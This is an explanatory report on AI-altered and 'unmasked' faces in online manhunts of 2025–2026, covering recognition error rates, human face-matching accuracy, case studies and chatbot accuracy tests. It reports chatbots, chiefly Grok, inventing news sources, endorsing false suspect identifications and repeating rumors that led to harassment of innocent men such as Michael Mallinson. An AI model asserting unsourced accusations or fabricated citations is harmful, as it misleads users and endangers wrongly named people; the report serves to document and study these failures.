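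The last two columns of the table below apply the ArcFace figures to a search of a million faces, including the right person's. The expected number of wrong matches is the number of strangers times the false match rate, and the chance of finding the right person is one minus the non-match rate.

| False match rate | Non-match rate, two real photographs (ArcFace) | Non-match rate, AI-unmasked (ArcFace) | Non-match rate, AI-unmasked (AdaFace) | Wrong matches in a million | Chance that the right person is among the matches |
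|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000% | 8.1% | 6.3% | about 10,000 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.0000% | 17.3% | 13.7% | about 1,000 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 28.6% | 23.1% | about 100 | 71% |
| 0.001% | 0.0006% | 40.7% | 33.8% | about 10 | 59% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0049% | 52.3% | 44.5% | about 1 | 48% |

At a false match rate of 0.01%, the search returns about 100 innocent people and has a 71% chance of also returning the right person. Somebody has to pick one face from that list. At 0.0001%, it returns about one innocent person and has a 48% chance of returning the right one. At that setting, 100 searches would produce about 100 wrong matches and 48 right ones, so roughly two out of three matches would be innocent people. With a real, unmasked photograph, the same setting would almost never miss the right person.

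The example assumes that the culprit is in the database, which a crowd cannot know. If the culprit is not, the strict search still returns at least one innocent person about 63% of the time. Ten users who each search with their own version of the face would together find about ten innocent people, or fewer if some versions match the same person.

These figures are less precise than they look. Cooper and Farid set the thresholds by fitting a bell curve to the scores for pairs of different people. If their 400 faces divide evenly by gender and race, they contain about 9,800 pairs of matching gender and race, far too few to observe a one-in-a-million event. The rates at the strictest thresholds therefore depend on the curve being accurate in its extreme tail. The non-match rates for real photographs must also come from a fitted curve, because 100 pairs are too few to measure a rate of 0.0001%.

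The false match rates also apply to pairs of the same gender and race. In a mixed database, many strangers would look nothing like the generated face, so a search at the 0.01% setting would probably return fewer than 100 wrong matches. But the researchers measured those rates on pairs of real photographs, and generated faces may match strangers more often, particularly if the model tends to draw typical faces. The rates also don't apply to a crowd comparing pictures by eye.

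### Sharpened faces in face recognition software

Sharpening a blurry face starts with more information than unmasking a covered one, because even a blurry photograph records something about every part of the face. The effect of sharpening on face recognition software varies widely between studies.

Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, built photo lineups from 491,414 web images of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. For each source photograph, the lineup held another photograph of the same person and five of people who looked similar. ArcFace, a facial recognition model, ranked the right face first in 89.5% of lineups. Its accuracy fell to 77.8% after the researchers ran every lineup photograph through one program that turns a face toward the camera and fills in hidden parts, and another that sharpens it. A different program that rebuilds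 the head in three dimensions, used alone, cut accuracy to 43.4%.

They also report 92.8% for selective use, in which a classifier predicts which lineups will fail and the software restores only those. That figure seems too favorable because it assumes repairing 31.9% of all failures and spoiling no successes, which requires knowing in advance which lineups will fail. When the researchers tested the classifier itself, restoration fixed 221 of the 3,178 failures the classifier had correctly predicted and spoiled 31 of the 292 lineups it had flagged by mistake. The net gain across the 48,965 images in that test was less than half a percentage point.

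*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result in favor of sharpening. Three of the five authors work for the Dubai Police, who also funded the research. The researchers used photographs of 3,000 people and damaged them in seven ways, including blur, heavy compression and shrinking. They then had a diffusion model restore each image and used the face recognition model ArcFace to compare it with another photograph of the same person. Restoration raised the recognition rate from 29.1% to 84.5% overall, and from 4.8% to 90.5% for images with one common kind of blur.

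Those numbers probably come from far fewer faces than 3,000. The paper's rate for each type of damage is a multiple of 1/21, such as 4.8%, 52.4% and 71.4%, which strongly suggests that each rate came from about 21 images. The damage was also artificial, and each image had only one kind, while real footage is often dark, compressed and blurred at once. The researchers did not search a large database, so the result gives little indication of how many strangers a sharpened face would match.

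*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition* (2026), guidance for police examiners from the US standards agency NIST, includes an example from a security camera. A search with the original image returned the right mugshot with a low score. After a generative tool sharpened the image, changing the shape of the mouth and adding detail and color around the eyes, the search no longer returned the right mugshot. NIST also warns that sharpened faces can give innocent people high scores, and tells examiners to compare every candidate with the original image.

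### How well people match faces

Online crowds mostly compare faces by eye, and people are worse at comparing strangers' faces than they tend to think. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) report that the average person is right 60% to 90% of the time on many tests of whether two photographs show the same stranger. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes some observers as nearly perfect and others as barely better than chance.

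High scores on face-matching tests come from easy conditions. In one well-known test, 300 people averaged 89.9% on pairs of clear, well-lit photographs taken in a single session. In another, 60 people averaged 66% when they compared a passport-style picture with a student ID photograph from months earlier. Poor footage lowers accuracy further. *Masked and elusive* cites an earlier experiment in which people recognized strangers from security camera images only 29% of the time, compared with 64% for better stills.

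*Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) measured how people's accuracy at matching faces falls as the faces get smaller. The researchers showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person. They kept one photograph in each pair sharp and shrank the other until only 5 to 30 pixels separated the pupils. They chose only difficult pairs, using the face recognition model ArcFace.

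| Pixels between the pupils | People: correct | People: average certainty | ArcFace: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Participants could answer "unsure", and these answers apparently counted as wrong, which would explain how accuracy fell below 50%. Their certainty changed little as their accuracy fell sharply. Even with the largest of the small images, they failed to tell the two people apart in almost a third of the pairs that showed different people.

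Trained staff make such mistakes too. Merino and colleagues describe the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a face search. The analyst rated the security camera image of the theft as poor. Two search programs returned a total of 486 candidates from about 49 million photographs. An expired license photograph of Williams was ninth on one list, and his current license photograph appeared on neither. The analyst nonetheless found several features that seemed to match.

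Carragher and Hancock note that pooling different people's judgments improves accuracy. Pooling helps most when people judge separately, so that their errors cancel out. It may help less on social media, where most people see a name and a side-by-side picture before making their own judgment.

People recognize familiar faces much better than unfamiliar ones. *Masked and elusive* cites accuracy above 73% for familiar people even in low-quality footage. The police therefore have good reason to publish a poor image unaltered, so that a colleague or relative may recognize the person. A generated face could prevent this by getting a feature such as the nose wrong.

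### Do sharpened faces help people or mislead them?

In the most direct test, from 2022, Velan and colleagues, most of whom worked for a forensic software company, shrank photographs of 30 world-famous people to 20 by 20 or 32 by 32 pixels. They then enlarged them with either a simple formula, which left them blurry, or one of two AI models, which sharpened them. Each of 135 volunteers saw half of the faces blurry and half sharpened, never the same celebrity twice, and typed the names of the people they recognized. The sharpened faces looked much better but were not considerably easier to recognize overall, and some faces were easier to recognize in the blurry version.

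The experiment is a limited guide to online searches because the volunteers were trying to recall famous faces, whereas a crowd usually compares strangers. The AI models were also much weaker than those people now use. No equivalent test from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, so nobody has shown experimentally whether current tools make people accuse the wrong person more or less often. To find out, researchers could show people either a blurry still or its sharpened version next to photographs of strangers, then count the false matches and record how confident people were in them.

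For now, the case that sharpened faces mislead people rests on combining two findings. People stay confident when the evidence in a picture is poor, and sharpening hides how poor it is. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes the second problem in restored security camera images, which look better but may contain invented texture that makes the likeness less accurate.

### Faces generated for the police

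Some researchers think generated faces can help identify suspects, and have built systems for police to use. The most developed, *IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is designed to replace the traditional police sketch. It generates a face from a very poor image of the suspect, a rough drawing of where the features sit, and a witness's description. It then searches a database and shows the witness the real person who most resembles it. The witness can stop there, or mark a region such as the nose and describe how it should change.

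In simulations, searching with the system's face returned the right person as the top match 84% of the time on one set of photographs and 85% on another. But the simulated witness had perfect information, because the researchers derived the drawing and the description from the true photograph, and the simulation undid changes that made the face less like it. They also tried the system with eight volunteers, who succeeded in 20 of 24 trials within the 20 minutes allowed. The volunteers could see the true photograph as they worked, and the database held only about 18,200 faces. In the failed trials, the system kept returning the same wrong person.

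In the same paper, when the researchers gave a restoration model only the poor image, with no drawing or description, the top match was right about 1% of the time according to one recognition system and 4% according to another. The image was only 8 by 8 pixels, worse than most footage that crowds work with. But the comparison shows that the success came from the drawing and the description, which supplied facts about the face that the image lacked, and a crowd with no witness has no such facts to add.

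Real witnesses would do worse than the simulated one, but nobody has measured by how much. The design also shows the witness a photograph of a real person in every round, and the witness may start to remember that person's face instead of the culprit's.

*TeLL-Me what you can't see* (Cavasin, Biasetton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with an easier task, generating new pictures of a known person from an existing photograph such as an FBI wanted poster. Recognition software matched the new pictures to the original with about 90% confidence. This could help police who already have a name and an old photograph. However, the software wrongly matched more people when the researchers gave it generated pictures along with the real one. The system also tended to lighten the skin of people from ethnic minorities, which could send a search toward the wrong group.

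### Whether better models will close the gap

Cooper and Farid allow that models may get better at rebuilding faces, but they argue that the difficulty lies in the nature of the task. Their own results give some reason to expect improvement. Gemini and Grok came much closer than ChatGPT on the half-removed faces, so some of ChatGPT's shortfall was due to the model rather than the task. Faces also have regularities that models have not fully learned, so future versions could well score above 0.52.

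Even a model that has learned everything eyes and foreheads reveal about chins can do no better than guess the most likely chin for a person with those eyes. That guess will be wrong for everyone whose chin is unusual, and an unusual chin is what would help people recognize them.

The detail the camera recorded limits what a blurry image can show. In Merino and colleagues' test, ArcFace judged 95.3% of the pairs correctly with only 10 pixels between the pupils, without the image being sharpened first. At 5 pixels it failed on most pairs, probably because too little of the face was left. Better software may get more from images near that limit, but sharpening cannot restore detail the camera never recorded.

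A model can recover facial details missing from a photo only by getting more information. Several frames of the same person supply some. A model might also recognize a famous person from the eyes and fill in the rest from its training data, which would work for a senator but not for a private citizen who isn't in that data. NIST's examples of errors range from twisted faces that anyone would distrust to changes too subtle to notice. A better model without more information would produce fewer of the obvious errors that now warn people off.

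## Generated faces in the searches of 2025 and 2026

Cooper and Farid measured how much a generated face differs from the real one, but the harm in a real search depends on what people do with the picture. Someone may run the face through a search engine, or notice that it looks like a neighbor, and arrive at a name. Someone who already has a name may attach the picture to make a post more convincing. People also alter pictures of a true suspect or a victim, which misrepresents someone already involved but accuses nobody new. Only the first use leads to an accusation against an innocent person whom the crowd might otherwise have left alone, though news reports tend to describe all three as AI misidentifying people.

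### Charlie Kirk, September 2025

On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University in Orem. Before anyone was in custody, the FBI released six security camera images of a "person of interest". According to DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025), only one showed his face from the front, and he was wearing a cap and sunglasses.

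On September 11, several X users asked Grok to enhance the FBI's pictures. According to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*, Grok drew a different man, replaced the flag and eagle on his shirt with a white patch of random shapes, and changed the shape of his sunglasses. One user asked for better quality and got a man who looked like the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

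The errors in the clothing mattered because a cap and sunglasses hid much of the face, and a relative might have recognized the shirt or the shoes. FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* points out a watch that appears in none of the FBI's photographs, and black shoelaces where the real ones seem to be white. Some of the altered pictures also carried the Utah station's watermark, presumably because users had given the tool a photograph the station had published. A viewer could easily have concluded that the station had released the invented face.

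The Washington County Sheriff's Office, in Utah, posted one of these pictures on Facebook with a visible Grok watermark and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect". A sergeant told a local television station that the sheriff had posted it himself to help, according to *Computer, Enhance*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter The Present Age. More than 1,000 people shared the post. The office later added a note that the picture seemed to be AI-enhanced and might distort the glasses and shirt. It refused to take the picture down, telling a commenter that government agencies are discouraged from deleting posts.

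On September 12, the authorities released a mugshot of Tyler Robinson, the 22-year-old they accuse of the killing. Users compared it with the Grok picture, saw that the nose, mouth and chin were different, and decided that the FBI had arrested the wrong man. They had mistaken the generated face for a real photograph. The problem is not limited to Grok. DW's fact-checkers used ChatGPT to make a similar fake that looked sharper than the original.

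In this case, the enhanced pictures distorted a suspect's appearance and cast doubt on his arrest. Users falsely named Michael Mallinson as the gunman, but none of these accounts of the enhanced pictures links them to that misidentification.

### An unmasked agent in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed him, but he kept his face covered, and the Department of Homeland Security refused to name him. X users took frames from a bystander's video published by the Minnesota Reformer, a news site, and asked Grok to remove his mask.

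*Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a picture of an unmasked man in the agent's tactical gear, holding a phone in one hand and pointing with the other. In some versions he was smiling, and in others he held the phone with both hands, so the tool had redrawn more than the covered part of the face. Because the gear and pose came from the real video, the picture could be mistaken for another frame of it.

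Some users said where the face had come from. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, quotes one user who explained that Grok had removed the mask, and another who presented the same man as the killer and asked whether anyone had seen him. A Facebook post told readers to call the Minneapolis police. According to *Computer, Enhance*, people were making or sharing such pictures on six platforms within hours. On Threads, thousands of people liked a post in which a user shared a generated face and suggested finding the man's address, though not his children's.

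By that evening people were sharing the picture with the name Steve Grove. *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (Thompson, 2026) reproduces a Facebook post from January 7 that named him as the agent, attached a generated face, gave a telephone number for the county prosecutor and told readers to demand that he be charged.

At least two men with that name were attacked, and neither was involved in the shooting. Steven Grove owns Sigwo Arms, a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and retired from the Army National Guard in 2023. He woke on January 8 to find his Facebook pages full of accusations. He told reporters that he had never been to Minnesota, did not work for ICE, never went by "Steve" and had 20 inches of hair. People threatened him and his family. Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal, so he had to use his shop's page to describe what had happened.

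The other man is the publisher and chief executive of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the state's largest newspaper. Hillis (2026), in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals*, reports that the publisher received thousands of hostile posts, including one that proposed finding "his address and whole history". Some users accused the paper of hiding the truth to protect him, and others called for a boycott. The paper blamed a "coordinated online disinformation campaign" but published no evidence that would rule out ordinary rumor. Its guide for readers, *Watch out for AI fakes and misinformation* (2026), said that people with good intentions might be sharing the false material.

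The Star Tribune was also the paper that found the agent's real name. Officials had said publicly that a car had dragged the same agent the previous June, and court records of that incident named him as Jonathan Ross. The paper published the name on January 8, a day after the shooting, without needing to see his unmasked face.

Ordinary pictures were also causing confusion. In an Associated Press fact-check, *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*, Goldin (2026) found photographs wrongly captioned as showing Good and images misrepresented as showing a Nazi tattoo on the agent.

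### Did the generated face produce the name?

Cooper and Farid (2026) state in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* that the unmasked image "led to" the naming of Steve Grove. In the abstract, they make the slightly weaker claim that the image fueled the misidentification. They cite an NPR report and the publisher's own newsletter.

The NPR report, which the Minnesota station MPR News carries on its website as *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, does not support the stronger wording. It says that the image began to circulate late on Wednesday, January 7, "along with a name", and that the origin of the name was not immediately clear. CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026), a Canadian report, makes a firmer claim, crediting NPR with reporting that the image had contributed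 to the false identification. Thompson could not establish how the name became attached to the agent, and Tuquero could not establish which accounts had first shared the pictures.

Renée DiResta, who studies online disinformation, told the newsletter's publisher that users had probably generated an unmasked face and run it through reverse image search, which returned the name. Hillis repeats this account, and no other source explains specifically how the face led to the name. DiResta was inferring what had happened, and nobody has published the search result or the post in which a user reported it.

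The explanation is plausible for several reasons. Grove's name had no known connection with the shooting, so people who started from the event itself had no obvious reason to choose it. The picture and the name appeared together on the first evening. Tuquero reports that the gun-shop owner resembles the man in the generated pictures, as one would expect if a search engine had matched the generated face with a photograph of him. Cooper and Farid found that an AI-unmasked face often fails to match a real photograph of the same person, so an image search could easily have missed the agent and returned a stranger.

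The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may have noticed it only after they had the name. Suppose one man in 20 looks enough like the generated face to convince an angry stranger, and a search for the name turns up 30 men called Steven Grove. The chance that at least one of them fits is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could find a lookalike by starting from the name instead of the face.

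The name "Steve" also raises a doubt, because the gun-shop owner says he never goes by it. The January 7 Facebook post used "Steve Grove", which is how the newspaper publisher is known. Someone may have shortened "Steven". Or someone who disliked the newspaper may have put its publisher's name under a picture that was already going around, and users may then have found the Missouri man while looking for people with that name.

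People probably got the name from the generated face, but the evidence does not prove it. To settle the question, researchers would need to find the earliest post that used the name and the earliest generated image, and compare their times. Repeating the image search now would prove little, because the results would include the many articles that show the picture beside the name.

Even if DiResta is right, the picture affected the two men differently. It may have led users to the gun-shop owner because of his face. The publisher came under attack because he shared a name with the man users thought they had found.

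### Alex Pretti and the drawn gun

On January 24, 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Several people filmed it, and users again tried to sharpen the footage. This time they mostly wanted to know what had happened, especially whether Pretti had been holding a gun. Kristi Noem, then the Homeland Security secretary, reportedly said he had been "brandishing" one. Local authorities said the agents shot him after taking his legally registered firearm.

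One picture shared thousands of times began as a blurry frame of real video in which Pretti falls beside an agent with a handgun. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) reports that an AI tool, which it does not identify, left a kneeling agent without a head or hands and merged a leg with a gun on the ground. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the altered image during a speech in the Senate, and his office later said that staff had not realized it had been altered.

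Other images were altered on the disputed question of what Pretti was holding. Verified footage from several angles showed a phone, but the altered images showed what appeared to be a gun. Giancarlo Fiorella, the research director at Bellingcat, told CP24 that the department had released a photograph of the weapon it confiscated and that users were trying to find it in the blurry video. The tools drew a sharp, detailed weapon that did not match the original. An "AI enhanced" video of the shooting, viewed 45 million times on Facebook, showed a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks that were not in the real recording.

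The television channel MS NOW broadcast a portrait of Pretti that someone had altered to give him broader shoulders, tanner skin and a smaller nose. The channel had taken the image from the internet without knowing it was altered.

These pictures distorted a victim, and no account describes users naming an innocent person as one of the agents because of them. But the false gun incriminated Pretti and supported one side's version of a disputed killing. *Computer, Enhance* adds that people began to dismiss genuine footage as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Once enough fakes are in circulation, anyone can claim that a real recording is fake.

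### A masked kidnapper and a dead gunman

Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the television host Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona. Her family last saw her on January 31, 2026, and reported her missing the next day. On February 10, the FBI released dark, grainy footage from her doorbell camera showing an armed figure in a ski mask.

X users asked Grok to take off the mask, and one with a large following called the result "better than nothing". Others demanded that the FBI add color to the footage. At one user's request, Grok put a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with Palestinians, on the figure's head. *Computer, Enhance* does not mention users accusing anyone by name because of the generated faces. The keffiyeh picture shows that someone can also pick a group to blame and then have the tool redraw the suspect to fit.

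On August 1, 2026, Chad Williams, 24, opened fire at an In-N-Out Burger restaurant in Twin Falls, Idaho, and then killed himself. That day an X account posted a picture of a man holding a weapon and described it as "enhanced." The post drew more than 1.4 million views. The New York Post published the picture on August 1 and 2, crediting an X user.

Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, found a blurrier version of the picture in the Post that had been on Facebook and Reddit on August 1. It had the same red wall, bush and grip on the weapon, so users had probably sharpened it. Nobody has established where the blurry version came from or which tool people used. Two computer scientists pointed to a wavy wall and to forearms that joined the weapon unnaturally. On August 3, ABC News published a college's photograph of Williams, a man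 with dark hair and glasses whose features did not match the picture in the Post.

People in Twin Falls also accused the wrong men. East Idaho News' *Authorities combating mountain of misinformation surrounding In-N-Out shooting* reports that many users had settled on a local resident hours before police named Williams. The police chief cleared the resident at a briefing on Sunday, August 2, and the department had to repeat the denial that evening. A blog post claiming that the authorities had identified him stayed online. After police released Williams's name, users harassed a serviceman also called Chad Williams. Publishing the true name had created a new target, as releasing a detained man's name did in Providence. The report mentions no generated image in either accusation, so the altered picture apparently didn't contribute to them.

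### Later cases and a comparison

An altered photograph can also suggest a false motive for a correctly identified suspect. After the shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner in April 2026, users shared a picture of the suspect, Cole Allen, in an Israeli army T-shirt, and conspiracy theorists used it to blame Israel. Israel National News reported that an analysis by the New York Post and the verification company Storyful found that moles on his face had moved or vanished and that an ear had changed shape.

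Altered pictures have also appeared in the Sam Hyde hoax. After a mass shooting in Minneapolis on September 2, 2026, users blamed "Samantha Hyde", an invented transgender suspect, and posted a portrait. Lead Stories' *Suspect In Minneapolis Mass Shooting Was NOT Trans Shooter Samantha Hyde* (2026) found several signs that someone had altered it digitally. State investigators identified the suspect as a 35-year-old man. In a version of the hoax about Bend, Oregon, six weeks later, users posted a real photograph from an arrest in Virginia.

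The table sorts the cases in which people altered or generated a picture. "Unknown" means that the reports do not identify the tool.

| Case | Starting picture | Tool | Innocent person named because of the picture? | What the picture did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Kirk, September 2025 | FBI security camera stills | Grok | None reported | Distorted the suspect |
| Renee Good, January 2026 | Bystander video of a masked agent | Grok | Probably: Steven Grove, and through his name the publisher | Probably produced the accusation |
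| Alex Pretti, January 2026 | Bystander video and a portrait | Unknown | None reported | Distorted the victim |
| Nancy Guthrie, February 2026 | FBI doorbell footage | Grok | None reported | Gave an unknown culprit an invented face |
| Correspondents' Dinner, April 2026 | A photograph of the suspect | Unknown | None reported | Distorted the suspect |
| Twin Falls, August 2026 | A blurry still of unknown origin | Unknown | None reported | Distorted the gunman |
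| "Samantha Hyde", September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No, the suspect was invented | Decorated a hoax |

A generated face seems to have produced an accusation in only one of the seven cases, and the evidence for that one is circumstantial. The list leans toward pictures that attracted fact-checkers, so it is a poor guide to how often generated faces lead to accusations in smaller crimes. It also misses cases in which someone sees a generated face, thinks of a former colleague and tells only the police.

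In Minneapolis the agent's face was completely hidden, his agency would not name him, and many people wanted him prosecuted. The Guthrie footage was similar, and users generated faces from it in the same way, but no name is known to have become widely associated with those faces. A generated face therefore does not reliably lead to a name. Someone also has to run a search or recognize a resemblance, and other people have to believe the result.

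### False likenesses and police work

Before Robinson's arrest, Jim Bueermann, a former police chief in Redlands, California, told FOX 13 News that the enhanced Kirk pictures were hampering the investigation. He expected them to produce false tips that would waste the FBI's time. He also thought that someone who suspected the right man might not call because the man did not look like the more widely shared fake. Missed calls could do more harm than false tips, and police would not know about them.

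In that case, the real pictures still helped identify the suspect. According to the prosecutors' charging document, Robinson's mother saw the photograph of the gunman on the news and thought it looked like her son. He was in custody within two days of the shooting. The fakes may have led some people to send in useless tips or keep quiet, but any delay must have been short.

During the Brown University manhunt, which lasted longer, the Providence police chief warned the public that AI images could hamper the investigation, according to The Center Square, a news service. McCarthy reported that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse worried rumors could overwhelm the tip lines. The City of Providence's *Independent review finds Providence response highly effective* (2026), a summary of the review it commissioned, recommends better systems for sorting large volumes of public tips but does not mention AI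 images. If generated faces had sent detectives after the wrong people, the summary would probably have mentioned it, though the full review may go into more detail.

In the other cases, false faces posed less risk to police work. The federal government already knew which agent had shot Renee Good, so a false face could not send officials looking for the wrong man. It could still waste the time of staff who answered phones at the Minneapolis police and the county prosecutor's office, since posts urged people to call both. The Twin Falls gunman was dead, and the department's extra work was denying rumors about innocent men that did not depend on the altered picture. The Guthrie kidnapping was the case most exposed to false tips, because the masked suspect was still at large. *Computer, Enhance* asserts that the Grok pictures made things worse for the people trying to find Guthrie, but it gives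 no example of a tip or police time lost to them.

An altered picture probably affects tips most when the police publish it, because callers are then responding to that face. The sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, posted an AI-altered image to help identify people connected with a break-in at a motor speedway. *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (Weston, 2026) reports that the office took the picture down and that the sheriff, Drew Robinson, ended the practice in September 2026. Police elsewhere could measure the effect with little effort by asking each caller which picture prompted the call.

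## Chatbots that repeat or confirm a false name

An AI-generated face probably led people to the name Steve Grove, but a chatbot can strengthen a false accusation without generating an image. Someone sees a name in a post and asks the chatbot whether it is right. The chatbot searches recent posts and web pages, many of which repeat the rumor, and summarizes them in the tone of a news report. The user then seems to have two sources, the post and the chatbot's answer, but both rest on the same claim.

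### Michael Mallinson

On September 10, 2025, shortly after a gunman killed Charlie Kirk in Utah, Michael Mallinson's daughter called to tell him that people online were naming him as the killer. Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, was in Toronto. He looks somewhat like a man police had briefly detained at the scene.

The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the rumor apparently began with an X account called Fox 11 Reno. The account had nothing to do with the Fox station in Reno, Nevada. It seems to have existed to earn advertising money by drawing visitors to its own website. Until late 2024 it had used another name and posted only in Spanish. Other users soon repeated the claim and credited it to "Fox", and one of their posts received nearly 3 million views.

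The same day, Schenk (2025) pointed out in *Viral 'Michael Mallinson' Photo Does NOT Match Image of Charlie Kirk Shooting* that the authorities had not named anyone and that the photograph did not match pictures from the scene.

Some users asked Grok about the suspect. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) reproduces a reply that named Mallinson as the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of the three had reported this. Grok may have cited Fox because of the fake station's name, but there is no similar explanation for the other two. Grok also wrote that the photograph appeared to show Mallinson at the scene, endorsing the mistaken face comparison as well as the name.

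CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before officials named Tyler Robinson. Grok eventually posted a correction, but by then the wrong name and face had spread across X. Strangers sent Mallinson abusive messages on Facebook. He reported the matter to the police and tried to remove himself from social media, where he had been supporting people with a rare form of arthritis.

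Grok's replies about this rumor added the false claim that major newsrooms had checked the story. Grok did not start the rumor, and thousands of posts spread it without Grok.

### Wrong names in headlines and search results

A chatbot's mistake can also reach people who never asked it to check anything. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, X displayed news summaries that Grok had written from users' posts. One named the wrong man as the gunman and called him a member of antifa, a loose far-left network. Another reported that Vice President Kamala Harris had been shot, apparently because Grok had taken users' sarcasm literally. The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk Wants His AI Bot to Deliver the News* (2024) notes that Twitter employed people to write such summaries until Musk disbanded the team.

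Google's AI Overview, the summary that sometimes appears above search results, made a similar error during the Kirk manhunt. When CBS News searched for the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shooting, the overview identified that person as the FBI's person of interest, even though the search did not ask about a suspect.

In June 2025, Grok falsely linked a Minnesota doctor to Vance Boelter, the man accused of shooting two state lawmakers. KNSI's *Grok falsely links CentraCare physician to Minnesota lawmaker shooting suspect* (2025) reports that the doctor has the same surname as Boelter but no connection to him. The police had already named the right man, so Grok probably made the link because of the surname. In a similar confusion over names, people in Twin Falls later harassed a namesake of the gunman.

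### Why the answer follows the rumor

Grok takes some of its information from posts on X, and other chatbots search the web. In the first hours after an attack, those sources contain many copies of the rumor and few reliable reports. Musk described the summaries as "aggregated input from millions of users", but aggregation gives extra weight to a claim that many people have copied from one account.

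People can also supply false material deliberately. After two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok misidentified Ahmed al Ahmed, the shop owner who had disarmed one of them, as an IT worker called Edward Crabtree. AAP FactCheck's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* traced the invented name to a website created on the day of the attack. Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* adds that the site's address imitated that of an established Australian news outlet. A false name for a suspect could spread in the same way.

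Chatbots could decline to answer until reliable reports appear, and in 2024 they often did. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests the leading chatbots with ten false news claims. Its researchers word each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as an attempt to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. According to The Decoder, refusals fell from 31% to zero over the same period because the chatbots had gained live web search.

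Going by these figures, chatbots debunked the false claim in 51% of prompts in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Refusals fell by 31 points, of which about 14 became debunkings and 17 became repetitions of the claim. That may be a fair exchange for ordinary news, but it is a bad one for the name of a suspect, because a refusal makes the user wait a few hours, while a wrong confirmation can send strangers after an innocent person.

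Turning off search would not help, because the model would then have no information about that day's attack. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off search lowered accuracy on same-day US and Canadian news by 31 to 46 percentage points. With search on, over 70% of all errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong source or no useful one.

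### How accurate the chatbots of 2026 are

Suzgun and colleagues ran the most thorough of the new tests. Over 14 days in February 2026, they generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reporting in six languages and asked six commercial chatbots to answer them. Four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, scores fell by about 16 points on average.

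The researchers then altered a detail in some questions so that each rested on a false premise. One question asked who the six survivors of a California avalanche were, and offered the BBC's description of the nine people who died as an answer. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions each answered 100 altered ones and did much worse.

| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Answered correctly anyway |
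|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Guessing would have scored about 17%. Grok often found the right facts without noticing that the question had a false premise, while Claude often noticed the false premise and still chose a wrong answer. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Asking why Michael Mallinson shot Charlie Kirk also assumes something false, whereas asking "is this true?" allows the chatbot to answer no.

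Answering the test's ordinary questions was easier than answering questions during a manhunt in one respect, because each came from a published BBC article and so had a reliable answer. In the first hours after an attack, the right answer is often that nobody knows, and chatbots got no credit for saying so on the ordinary questions.

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, tested newer models in May 2026 on 3,135 prompts about politics, about a third of them on current events. They counted the answers that contained no false claim:

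| Chatbot | Answers with no false claim | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 91.1% | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 3.62% |

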